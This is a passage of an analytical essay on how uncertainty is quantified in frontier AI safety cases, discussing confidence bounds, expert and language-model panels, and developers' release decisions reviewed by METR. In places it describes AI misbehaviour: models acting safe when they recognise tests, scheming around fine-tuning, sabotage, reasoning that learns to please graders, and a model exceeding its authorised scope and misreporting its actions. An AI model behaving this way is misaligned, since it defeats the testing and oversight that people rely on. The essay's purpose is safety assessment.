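The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant, subtracts the risk in a world without it, and releases the assistant only if the difference is below the threshold. (The printed formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.) Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, each success does $1 billion of damage, and the assistant raises the average chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. The assistant adds $100 million a year to expected damage.

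Red-teaming continues after release, and the developer commits to fixing any problem within a month. In a simulation with example values, a new jailbreak that defeats every safeguard takes three months to push the risk over the threshold, because attackers need time to use it. The one-month limit would therefore be short enough even if the true time were half the estimate. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about harms that an attacker could cause within days.

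### How the width accumulates

Suppose the developer has a 95% upper bound for each of the three factors and multiplies them together. The product is a valid bound on the risk if all three hold. Each can fail 5% of the time, and if the failures never coincide, at least one fails 15% of the time. The developer can therefore guarantee only 85% confidence in the product. To guarantee 95%, it needs a 98.3% bound for each factor. This is the Bonferroni correction again, which works however the errors are related.

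The guarantee can be very pessimistic. Suppose the three factors are independent and log-normal (their logarithms follow normal distributions). Multiplying their 95% bounds then gives a bound with 99.8% confidence, because all three are rarely high at once.

The same cancelling narrows the whole interval. If each of the three factors has a 95% interval from a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate, multiplying the ends gives a range of a thousandfold either way. With independent errors, the squares of the widths add on a logarithmic scale, so the product's range is a factor of 10^√3, or about 54, either way. But if the errors rise and fall together, perhaps because the same experts underestimated attackers in every respect, the thousandfold range is correct.

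Even a red-team exercise large enough to remove all uncertainty about the chance of success would still leave the product with a 26-fold uncertainty. The developer would usually learn more by working on the most uncertain factor, even if it is harder to measure.

Wide uncertainty also raises the expected harm, because the high values pull up the average. If the harm estimate is the product of three independent factors, each uncertain tenfold, its mean is about eight times its median. Clymer and colleagues set their threshold in terms of expected harm, so a developer whose median estimate was a quarter of the threshold would have an expected harm of twice the threshold.

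A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by making a comparative claim. If the assistant in the example above would raise the chance of success to 5% without safeguards, the safeguards remove seven eighths of the increase in risk, whatever the number of attempts and the damage from each success. Clymer and colleagues aim for a similar comparison, in which the safeguarded assistant is about as risky as a less capable model without safeguards. The unknown factors cancel only if they are the same for both models, and they would differ if the more capable model attracted more attackers.

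### Doubt about the argument

Multiplying bounds assumes the safety argument is sound, but the developer may have missed a route to harm or hired a red team less skilled than the real attackers. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) calculates how much such doubts can matter.

Suppose an assessor believes that a system's failure rate is below b, with a doubt of x, and won't say anything more specific. The most pessimistic belief consistent with this puts a probability of x on a system that always fails, and 1 − x on a failure rate of exactly b. The chance of failure on the next use is then

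x × 1 + (1 − x) × b = x + b − xb

With x = 1% and b = 0.1%, the result is about 1.1%. If a developer's threshold is 1%, the worst case exceeds it even though the measured bound is only a tenth of the threshold. Reducing b can't bring the worst case below the threshold, because it would be 1% even if b were zero. Halving the doubt, x, would reduce the worst case to about 0.6%.

Bishop and colleagues consider the formula too pessimistic to be useful on its own. A system that always fails would fail its first test, so tests without a failure quickly rule out the worst possibilities. If an assessor is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.05%, the worst-case probability of failure falls from 1.05% before testing to 0.057% after 50 tests without a failure. As in conservative Bayesian inference, the worst case can't fall below the stated rate, here 0.05%, unless the assessor assigns some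 probability to the system having no faults.

The tests help only if they resemble real use and the testers notice every failure. With AI models, the doubt is often about these conditions. If a dangerous model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 50 clean results are as likely from that model as from a safe one, and the doubt stays at 1%. The original formula then applies, though its assumption that the model always fails if the argument is wrong may be too extreme. If the developer can show that the failure rate would be at most 10% even in that case, the worst case is 0.2%.

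The formula also applies only to a single use, because the assessor's doubt is about one argument, which is either right or wrong for every use. In the worst case consistent with the assessor's belief, the chance of 1,000 uses without a failure is 36%. Treating 1.1% as the failure rate for 1,000 independent uses would instead put that chance at about 1 in 63,000. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend finding the worst case separately for each question.

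### Assurance 2.0 and the cyber-misuse argument

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate confidence in a whole argument. They used Assurance 2.0, a three-stage method by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. The developer first builds an argument in which the evidence supports the top claim through logically valid steps. Critics then look for "defeaters", reasons to doubt any part of the argument, and the developer has to answer them. Finally, the developer decides whether any remaining doubts are small enough to accept. Probabilities are used only after the argument has passed the logical checks.

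Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a published template for an inability argument, meaning an argument that a model isn't capable of causing serious harm. The top claim was that deploying the model posed no unacceptable cyber risk. For new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance, the supporting claim was that the developer would detect an attack within one day, revise the safety case within five days and take the model offline within one more. One obvious defeater was that some past attacks went undetected for weeks. Another was that managers under commercial pressure might not follow the shutdown plan.

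This fragment has seven elements that need a probability: three pieces of evidence, a supporting assumption for each, and the assumption that the three stages follow each other without delay. Barrett and colleagues gave them illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gives 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. The other method subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the guaranteed confidence is zero.

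To reach 95% confidence overall, each element would need about 99.3% under either method. The paper describes both methods as assuming independence, but only multiplication needs it. Adding the doubts gives a valid lower bound however the elements are related, for the same reason that three 95% bounds all hold together with at least 85% probability.

Both methods penalise developers for breaking an argument into smaller steps. A developer who is 95% confident in a single broad step gets an overall confidence of 95%. If the developer splits that step into seven and is 98% confident in each, the product is only 87%, although the second argument is easier to check. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the result to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues note that such adjustments are subjective.

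Separate arguments for the same claim can raise confidence. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are wrong. If they share an assumption that accounts for all the doubt, that chance is still 10%, and the second argument does not raise confidence.

#### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues also wanted a repeatable way to get the probabilities, so they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini with 40 assigned roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers changed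 least between rounds.

On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were resolved after the model's training cutoff, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters but gave less extreme probabilities. Its good calibration can therefore make it look more useful than it is, as with the climatological forecaster.

The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was true. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and the other, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, at 19%. Over ten runs, the standard deviations were between four and seven percentage points, so the procedure gives similar answers each time, but copies of one model can repeat the same mistake.

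If the estimates are right, the chance that none of the defeaters is true is about 1 in 3,700 if they are independent and 27% if they are as closely related as possible. The combined figure depends heavily on how the defeaters are related, which the panel didn't estimate. However, Barrett and colleagues expected further work to remove or reduce most of these doubts.

They concluded that absolute confidence figures were hard to justify. Many of the inputs are judgements about future events, small doubts accumulate quickly, and the method provides no standard for how much confidence is enough. They agreed with Bloomfield and Rushby that the figures are best used for comparisons. In their example, resolving the doubt about slow detection raises confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving the doubt about shutdown raises it only to 20%. This difference is a good reason to investigate detection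 first, even if neither total is reliable.

### Checking and weighting experts

Expert estimates are easier to trust if the same experts have done well on questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested panels of language models this way. Each panel predicted an AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark after seeing how other agents had performed on it. The average error for the two strongest panel models was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. But the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true rate in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

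Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated intervals. Doing so could badly mislead a developer about a product of several factors. If three bounds each hold 80% of the time, the resulting bound on their product is guaranteed to hold at least 40% of the time, not 85%.

Discussion can make the problem worse by reducing disagreement without adding information. In one experiment with AI panellists, the difference between estimates from panellists with different roles but the same underlying model fell from 2.4 points to 0.5 after feedback. For panellists with the same role but different models, it fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. A developer should therefore keep the first-round estimates and use more than one model.

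Human panels can disagree even more. In an earlier study that Lorenz and Fritz reanalysed, two panels of security experts estimated how much AI systems of various abilities would help someone develop malware. The panels' average estimates differed by a mean of 16.6 points. A developer who had consulted only one panel wouldn't have known about the disagreement.

#### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model uses a test of this kind to decide how much weight each expert gets. Alongside the questions of interest, the experts answer others from their field whose answers the analyst already knows. For each quantity, they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The analyst calculates a calibration score, which is the probability of a record at least as far from the stated percentages as the expert's, if those percentages were accurate. An information score measures how concentrated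 the expert's distributions are compared with a broad background distribution. The weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score

and experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

Suppose two experts each give 90% intervals for 20 known quantities. The first expert's intervals contain 18 of the true values, as expected. The second expert's intervals are much narrower but contain only 10. A well-calibrated expert would have a result that bad about once in 140,000 such tests, so the second expert gets almost no weight. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so narrow intervals help only an expert who is also reasonably well calibrated. This resembles the rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

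To test whether the weights help, an analyst has to calculate them from some of the known questions and score the combined forecast on the rest. Using the same questions for both would favour the weighted forecast, because the analyst chose the weights to fit those answers. The weights don't always change the result much. A 2019 study used Cooke's method to combine 22 experts' forecasts of how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Lorenz and Fritz found that the study's weighted median for 2050 under high warming was close to the median with equal weights. They compared only the medians, so this doesn't show which intervals were better.

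In AI safety, the main difficulty is finding suitable test questions. Experts could predict benchmark results, as the language models did, but those who do this well may still be poor at predicting how many criminals will use a new model. The method could at least identify experts whose intervals are far too narrow.

### Expert-elicited models of AI risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI and its collaborators, is the most detailed published attempt to use expert elicitation to quantify the risks of AI misuse. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, including phishing, ransomware and espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of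 completing each step in the attack.

The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They answered separately, discussed their reasons, and then answered again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, presents this four-part question as a way to reduce overconfidence.

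A single ransomware model required up to 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers used human experts only for that model. Simulated experts, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, supplied estimates for all nine models. To combine the human estimates, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random and drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. This keeps a pessimistic expert's high estimates together, so the results account for some of the correlation between estimates. Ignoring that correlation would make the interval too narrow.

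Human and simulated experts' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied. If three factors are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower. For the ransomware model as a whole, the two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human estimates were also so skewed that their mean was above the middle half of the results.

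In two of the nine scenarios, the results suggested that current AI reduced the risk. This was partly because the simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But overconfidence also contributed to the apparent reduction, because they replaced some wide, skewed ranges estimated for a world without AI with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the mean.

The researchers had no known answers to score the human experts against, so they checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This variation is a reason not to treat all the experts' ranges as equally reliable, although an expert with a low correlation isn't necessarily wrong, since the group could be mistaken.

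Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at present. They also note that their models leave out improvements in defence and entirely new kinds of attack. These omissions affect the result in opposite directions, and the calculated intervals do not account for either of them.

### Numbers or qualitative confidence

Many safety engineers would rather not put a number on their confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found that most analyses in frontier AI safety cases were qualitative, and doubted that many quantitative methods from other industries would transfer. They are more concerned that developers look for evidence of safety only when a model is ready for release. In their view,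 aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests. A precise confidence figure for a finished model could distract from that earlier work.

Qualitative confidence has its own problem, because it leaves unstated the probability of danger on which the release decision depends. If a false clearance is 99 times as bad as a false hold, releasing the model makes sense only when that probability is below 1%. A developer who releases it with "high confidence" is implicitly claiming that the probability is that low. Stating the figure gives critics something specific to dispute, though it doesn't make the figure accurate.

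Asking for numbers can also reveal that people are answering different questions. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with their own panels, the estimates of ransom payments were unexpectedly low. The instructions gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and the amount those victims pay, but left it unclear whether the estimate should cover only paying victims. Most of the simulated experts had started by multiplying the two figures. When the instructions specified that only paying victims counted, one panel's estimates were within 6% of the human median. The ambiguity might have gone unnoticed if the panels had only described the payments as "moderate".

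On balance, developers should use numbers where they can, but shouldn't combine them into a single confidence figure and rely on it. They can report measured bounds separately from expert ranges, and check whether any defensible value would change the decision. An uncertainty of 54-fold doesn't change the decision if the estimated risk is a thousand times below the threshold, but if the risk is only ten times below, the decision depends on judgements that nobody has tested. Developers should list doubts about the argument separately, and give a number only if someone can explain where it came from.

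Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which Bishop and colleagues discuss, shows how a safety case can combine statistical bounds with expert judgement. Its software-based protection system was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for a simpler backup system. Regulators accepted the weaker figure on largely qualitative evidence about how engineers had produced and checked the software, and later statistical tests supported that figure with high confidence.

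An AI developer could similarly add a second safeguard when it can't show that the first is good enough. It would then need evidence that the two don't miss the same attacks.

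## How AI developers have decided when the evidence was wide

AI developers have had no statistical tests comparable to those that supported the safety case for Sizewell B. When they couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, they usually added safeguards or relied on the judgement of their own staff. METR has reviewed several of these decisions at Anthropic, and has tended to accept the conclusions but criticise the arguments for them.

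### Safeguards without a finding of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, though it hadn't established that the model needed them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They included classifiers, smaller models that check conversations and block dangerous ones. If the company couldn't show that a model was below this capability threshold, the policy required it to act as if the model were above it.

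Some of Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4 came from a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. In the model's system card, Anthropic treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. A rule based only on the estimate would have cleared the model, but the card gives a margin of 13 percentage points on each average. Even if those margins are 95% intervals, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4, so the trial didn't settle whether it was acceptable. Anthropic said it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, only that it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

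OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it treated the model as having High capability as a precaution and turned on the safeguards for that level.

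Both decisions make sense if safeguards are much less burdensome than a hold and prevent most of the harm, as in the earlier comparison of responses. They also let a company act before slower studies finish. But adding safeguards at one threshold doesn't establish whether a model has reached the next. Anthropic still had to show that Opus 4 was below the level that would require even stronger protections, which is harder to do for a more capable model.

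The precaution also depends on the safeguards running. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, its biology classifiers didn't run on conversations with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026. It also raised its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

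A company can vet contractors more easily than the public, so the gap in the classifiers' coverage may have added little risk. But tests of the classifiers would not have revealed the gap. If the classifiers prevent 95% of the harm in the channels where they run, and 10% of the potential harm comes through other channels, they prevent 85.5% of the harm overall. A red team that attacked only the protected channels would still report 95%, perhaps with a very narrow interval.

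### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's policy also covers the risk that AI automates research, including research on AI itself. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its models scored so high on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer measure further improvement. Anthropic therefore based its case that the risk was very low mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic reported that none of them said yes when asked whether Opus 4.6, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

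One of the 16 hadn't answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. None of the other 15 said yes. If the answers are independent, excluding the missing one raises the 95% upper bound on the share of staff who would say yes only from 17% to 18%.

Even a precise figure for that share wouldn't settle the decision, which depends on what the model can do. If the model could replace a researcher, and each respondent had an independent 50% chance of recognising this, the probability of all 15 saying no would be about 1 in 33,000, so unanimity would be overwhelming evidence against the capability. But the respondents work for the same company, use similar tools and answered the same question. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something they share, such as too little time with the model, would make all of them miss the capability. The survey can then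 reduce the odds of danger by a factor of five at most. A 10% probability of danger would fall to about 2%, and asking another thousand colleagues wouldn't lower it further.

Yes-or-no answers also don't show how uncertain respondents are. If every respondent put the chance at 30%, all of them would answer no, just as they would at 1%. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and recommended more detailed answer options.

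METR also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them by 19%. METR later surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but METR doubted that the true gain was so large. In a LessWrong discussion of an earlier round of Anthropic's evidence, wunan relayed the complaint that nearly saturated tests and a reported doubling of productivity did little to rule out a dramatic acceleration of research. One reply was that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

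If Anthropic's staff share this bias, their unanimous no is more reassuring, since the bias would push them towards yes. However, the bias appeared in estimates of time saved, and people who overestimate a tool's effect on their own work may still underestimate its ability to replace a colleague.

METR's most important objection was that the survey question was about the wrong event. AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully replace any researcher, and Anthropic left this possibility out of its argument.

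Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is fairly strong evidence, because many people were using the model and full automation would be hard to miss. The later evidence supports the rating, but it arrived after the release, so it couldn't have justified the decision at the time.

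Anthropic had already reduced how much depended on the survey by promising a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, written to the standard required for models above its research-automation threshold. It did this "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. Anthropic had taken the same kind of precaution with Opus 4, but with a set of filters instead of an argument about risk. The report on Opus 4.6 rated the risk that the model would deliberately undermine its users or developers as "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) agreed with the rating, but doubted that Anthropic's tests for misalignment were sensitive enough. If such tests would catch a dangerous model only half the time, a clean result only halves the odds that the model is dangerous.

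### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has published verbal ratings of this kind since October 2025, when it tried out the format in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

| Published | Models | Risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Deployed as of summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
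| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | In use up to 15 July 2026 | "low" |

The risk rose between February and April while the grade stayed the same, and readers can learn of the increase only from the added clause. Anthropic also wrote in the April report that it would have to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low.

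Anthropic made the August change in its second *Risk Report* (2026). It thought the evidence could still support "very low", but raised the grade mainly because of general uncertainty. It listed several limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believed and might recognise tests more often. Anthropic has also connected the change with the earlier cybersecurity incidents, so readers can't easily tell how much of it came from new signs of danger and how much from less trust in the old evidence.

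With an interval, readers could tell whether Anthropic had found more danger or had only become less sure. In the first case, a range of 0.01% to 0.1% might have moved to 0.03% to 0.3%. In the second, the lower end would have stayed at 0.01% while the upper end rose. The two cases call for different responses, because better tests could restore lost confidence but wouldn't make a dangerous model safer.

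Words for probability also mean different things to different people. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility", and Sherman Kent of the CIA later learned that they had meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reduces this problem by attaching probability ranges to its terms, so that "very unlikely" means at most 10%. A developer would need a much finer scale for catastrophes, probably in powers of ten, because a 10% chance and a 0.01% chance call for very different decisions.

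The advantage of verbal grades is that a developer can take all its doubts into account when choosing one, including those that a sampling interval leaves out. Anthropic's "low" is a judgement of this kind. Computing an interval for the same risk would require numbers that nobody has measured.

#### Combining grades

The August report also uses grades inside its argument, where they are harder to follow. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that it has missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, and gives four arguments for this. Two of them, based on experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones, support a grade of "unlikely". The other two, based on experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the training Anthropic actually used, support only "somewhat unlikely".

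Each argument alone supports a weaker conclusion than the claim, so the claim depends on how the arguments combine. If "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35% and the analyst starts from even odds, four independent arguments reduce the probability to about 2%. If the arguments share most of their assumptions, the probability could stay near 20%. Using numbers would at least make it easy to see how much the claim depends on how the arguments combine.

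The evidence had also become less reliable in places. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists problems from Anthropic's report, including training that exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from graders. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that graders like, which makes its reasoning worse evidence about its aims. Anthropic's report also contains a review by Claude, which can find errors but is hardly independent.

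#### METR's October review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that were missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

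They agreed with the "low" rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and safety training. The reason matters for the next release because a "low" rating based on good alignment might carry over to a more capable model trained in the same way, whereas one based on limited capability becomes less reliable with every improvement.

### An acceleration of about two

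METR's November reviews concerned a numerical threshold. Anthropic's latest policy, from July 2026, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) breaks this threshold into two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The second is that the increase is plausibly due to AI doing the research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

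In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

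The public statement, like xAI's decision to pass Grok 4.1, compares an estimate with a threshold and omits the error, even though Anthropic had discussed it privately. A small change in the baseline could also reverse the result. If AI had already raised the earlier pace of progress by 5%, the factor relative to research without AI would be 2.07 instead of 1.97.

Outside reviewers reached a similar figure for the period up to October 2026. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the interval as about 1.3 to 3.

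If that is a 95% interval with normal errors on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 50% chance that the true factor is above the threshold of two. With errors of this size, Anthropic could show that the factor was below the threshold only if its estimate were under about 1.4, and a critic could show that it was above only if the estimate were over about 2.8. Progress could therefore rise from well below the threshold to well above it without a conclusive result, and throughout that range the decision would depend on who bears the burden of proof.

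Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the definition. The policy's wording supports Cotra's reading of the second condition, which requires only a plausible cause. The policy doesn't specify a level of confidence for the first condition, so an estimate of two with a wide interval could support either side.

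Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers would have to be for progress to double. Progress comes from computing power as well as better methods, so if only methods sped up, they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. The agreement is encouraging but weak confirmation, because the calculation could easily give half or twice as much and staff have a poor record of estimating their own speed.

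#### Low risk with a crossed threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. An early-warning threshold is meant to be reached before the danger arrives, so reviewers can be confident that the present risk is low while being very unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold. But if developers wait for proof that a model has crossed it, they lose the time the warning was supposed to give them.

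METR had much better access for this work than in October, including extensive internal data. Readers can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers speed up their own research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

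Anthropic's reason is serious, because details of how to accelerate AI research could bring the feared outcome sooner. But withholding those details means that outsiders can see how wide METR's interval is but can't check how METR arrived at it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September that the field can't develop safety standards if it must rely on opaque judgement. Companies don't yet make structured claims about loss of control that others could verify, and it is hard to bound the risk even a few months ahead. Publishing the private estimate and its interval in August would have met part of this objection without revealing any research methods.

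### How company frameworks treat doubt

Anthropic changed how it handles uncertainty about risk in February 2026, with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It explained that thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed the quick biology tests, so Anthropic couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic could handle this uncertainty for its own models by adding precautionary safeguards, but a company that isn't sure a threshold has been crossed has a weak case for asking governments or rivals to act. Version 3 therefore gives a larger role to regular risk reports, in which Anthropic argues for an overall level of risk.

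Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that version 3 drops Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that the company can raise industry standards much more effectively if it is at the frontier.

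Flexibility helps when an old threshold turns out to be a poor measure of danger. But under the earlier version, an inconclusive result had a known consequence, and outsiders could check whether Anthropic had followed the rule. Under version 3, they can criticise a risk report but can less easily say in advance which result would stop a release. This matters most when a company grades its own evidence and loses money by delaying a release.

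*AI and Biological Risk* describes OpenAI's approach to biology as only slightly different from Anthropic's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Under version 2, from April 2025, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI first runs automated tests, having set in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. Experts can then investigate more deeply, for example with red-teaming. An internal group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

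OpenAI's framework doesn't require any particular confidence level. This lets OpenAI classify a model as High on incomplete evidence, as it did with ChatGPT Agent, but would also let a less cautious group wait for more evidence. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly and judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Such a clause is weak because every developer can use another's release to justify adjusting its own requirements.

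Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows for uncertainty by setting the alert thresholds for its tests below its "critical capability levels", so that a model should trigger an alert before it reaches a critical level. The gap works like a guard band that also allows for progress between tests. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and it began preparing safeguards.

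This allowance may have to be very large. With a critical level of 40 hours on METR's time horizon, tests every three months, and horizons that double every 3.6 months, developers would have to set the alert at about 22 hours just to allow for progress between tests. If they also allowed for an upper bound 5.5 times the estimate, as with Claude Opus 4.6, the alert would fall to about four hours. Most frontier models would already be over that level, so the alert would give developers little help in deciding which model to hold back. More frequent tests can reduce only the part of the allowance that covers progress between tests.

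### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had expected to use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the following month. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope its users had authorised, and the other tested whether it properly reported the actions it had taken.

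These reports give no scores, sample sizes or intervals. The new model's worse results on both evaluations are weak evidence by themselves, because a model exactly as safe as the old one would do worse on two independent evaluations about a quarter of the time. If OpenAI ran ten evaluations, an equally safe model would do worse on about five of them by chance. OpenAI may well have seen large differences, but outsiders can't tell whether the new model clearly failed or OpenAI responded cautiously to an inconclusive result.

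Caution would be easy to defend here even if the differences were small. A model that exceeds its authority or misreports its actions also undermines other safety evidence, because developers rely partly on agents' own reports of what they did. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay was short.

If the bar was the predecessor's performance, small declines could accumulate over several releases. A test that can't detect a 10% increase in the failure rate could pass seven models in a row, each with a failure rate 10% higher than the last, and the rate would almost double. Also setting a fixed upper limit on the failure rate would catch this.

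## What regulators and safety standards ask of uncertain evidence

In the cases above, developers mostly judged uncertain results by their own rules. Laws in the European Union and California now require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, and a similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws sets a confidence level or a maximum probability of harm. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and nuclear reactors do use such numbers, but for narrower questions.

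### The EU Code of Practice

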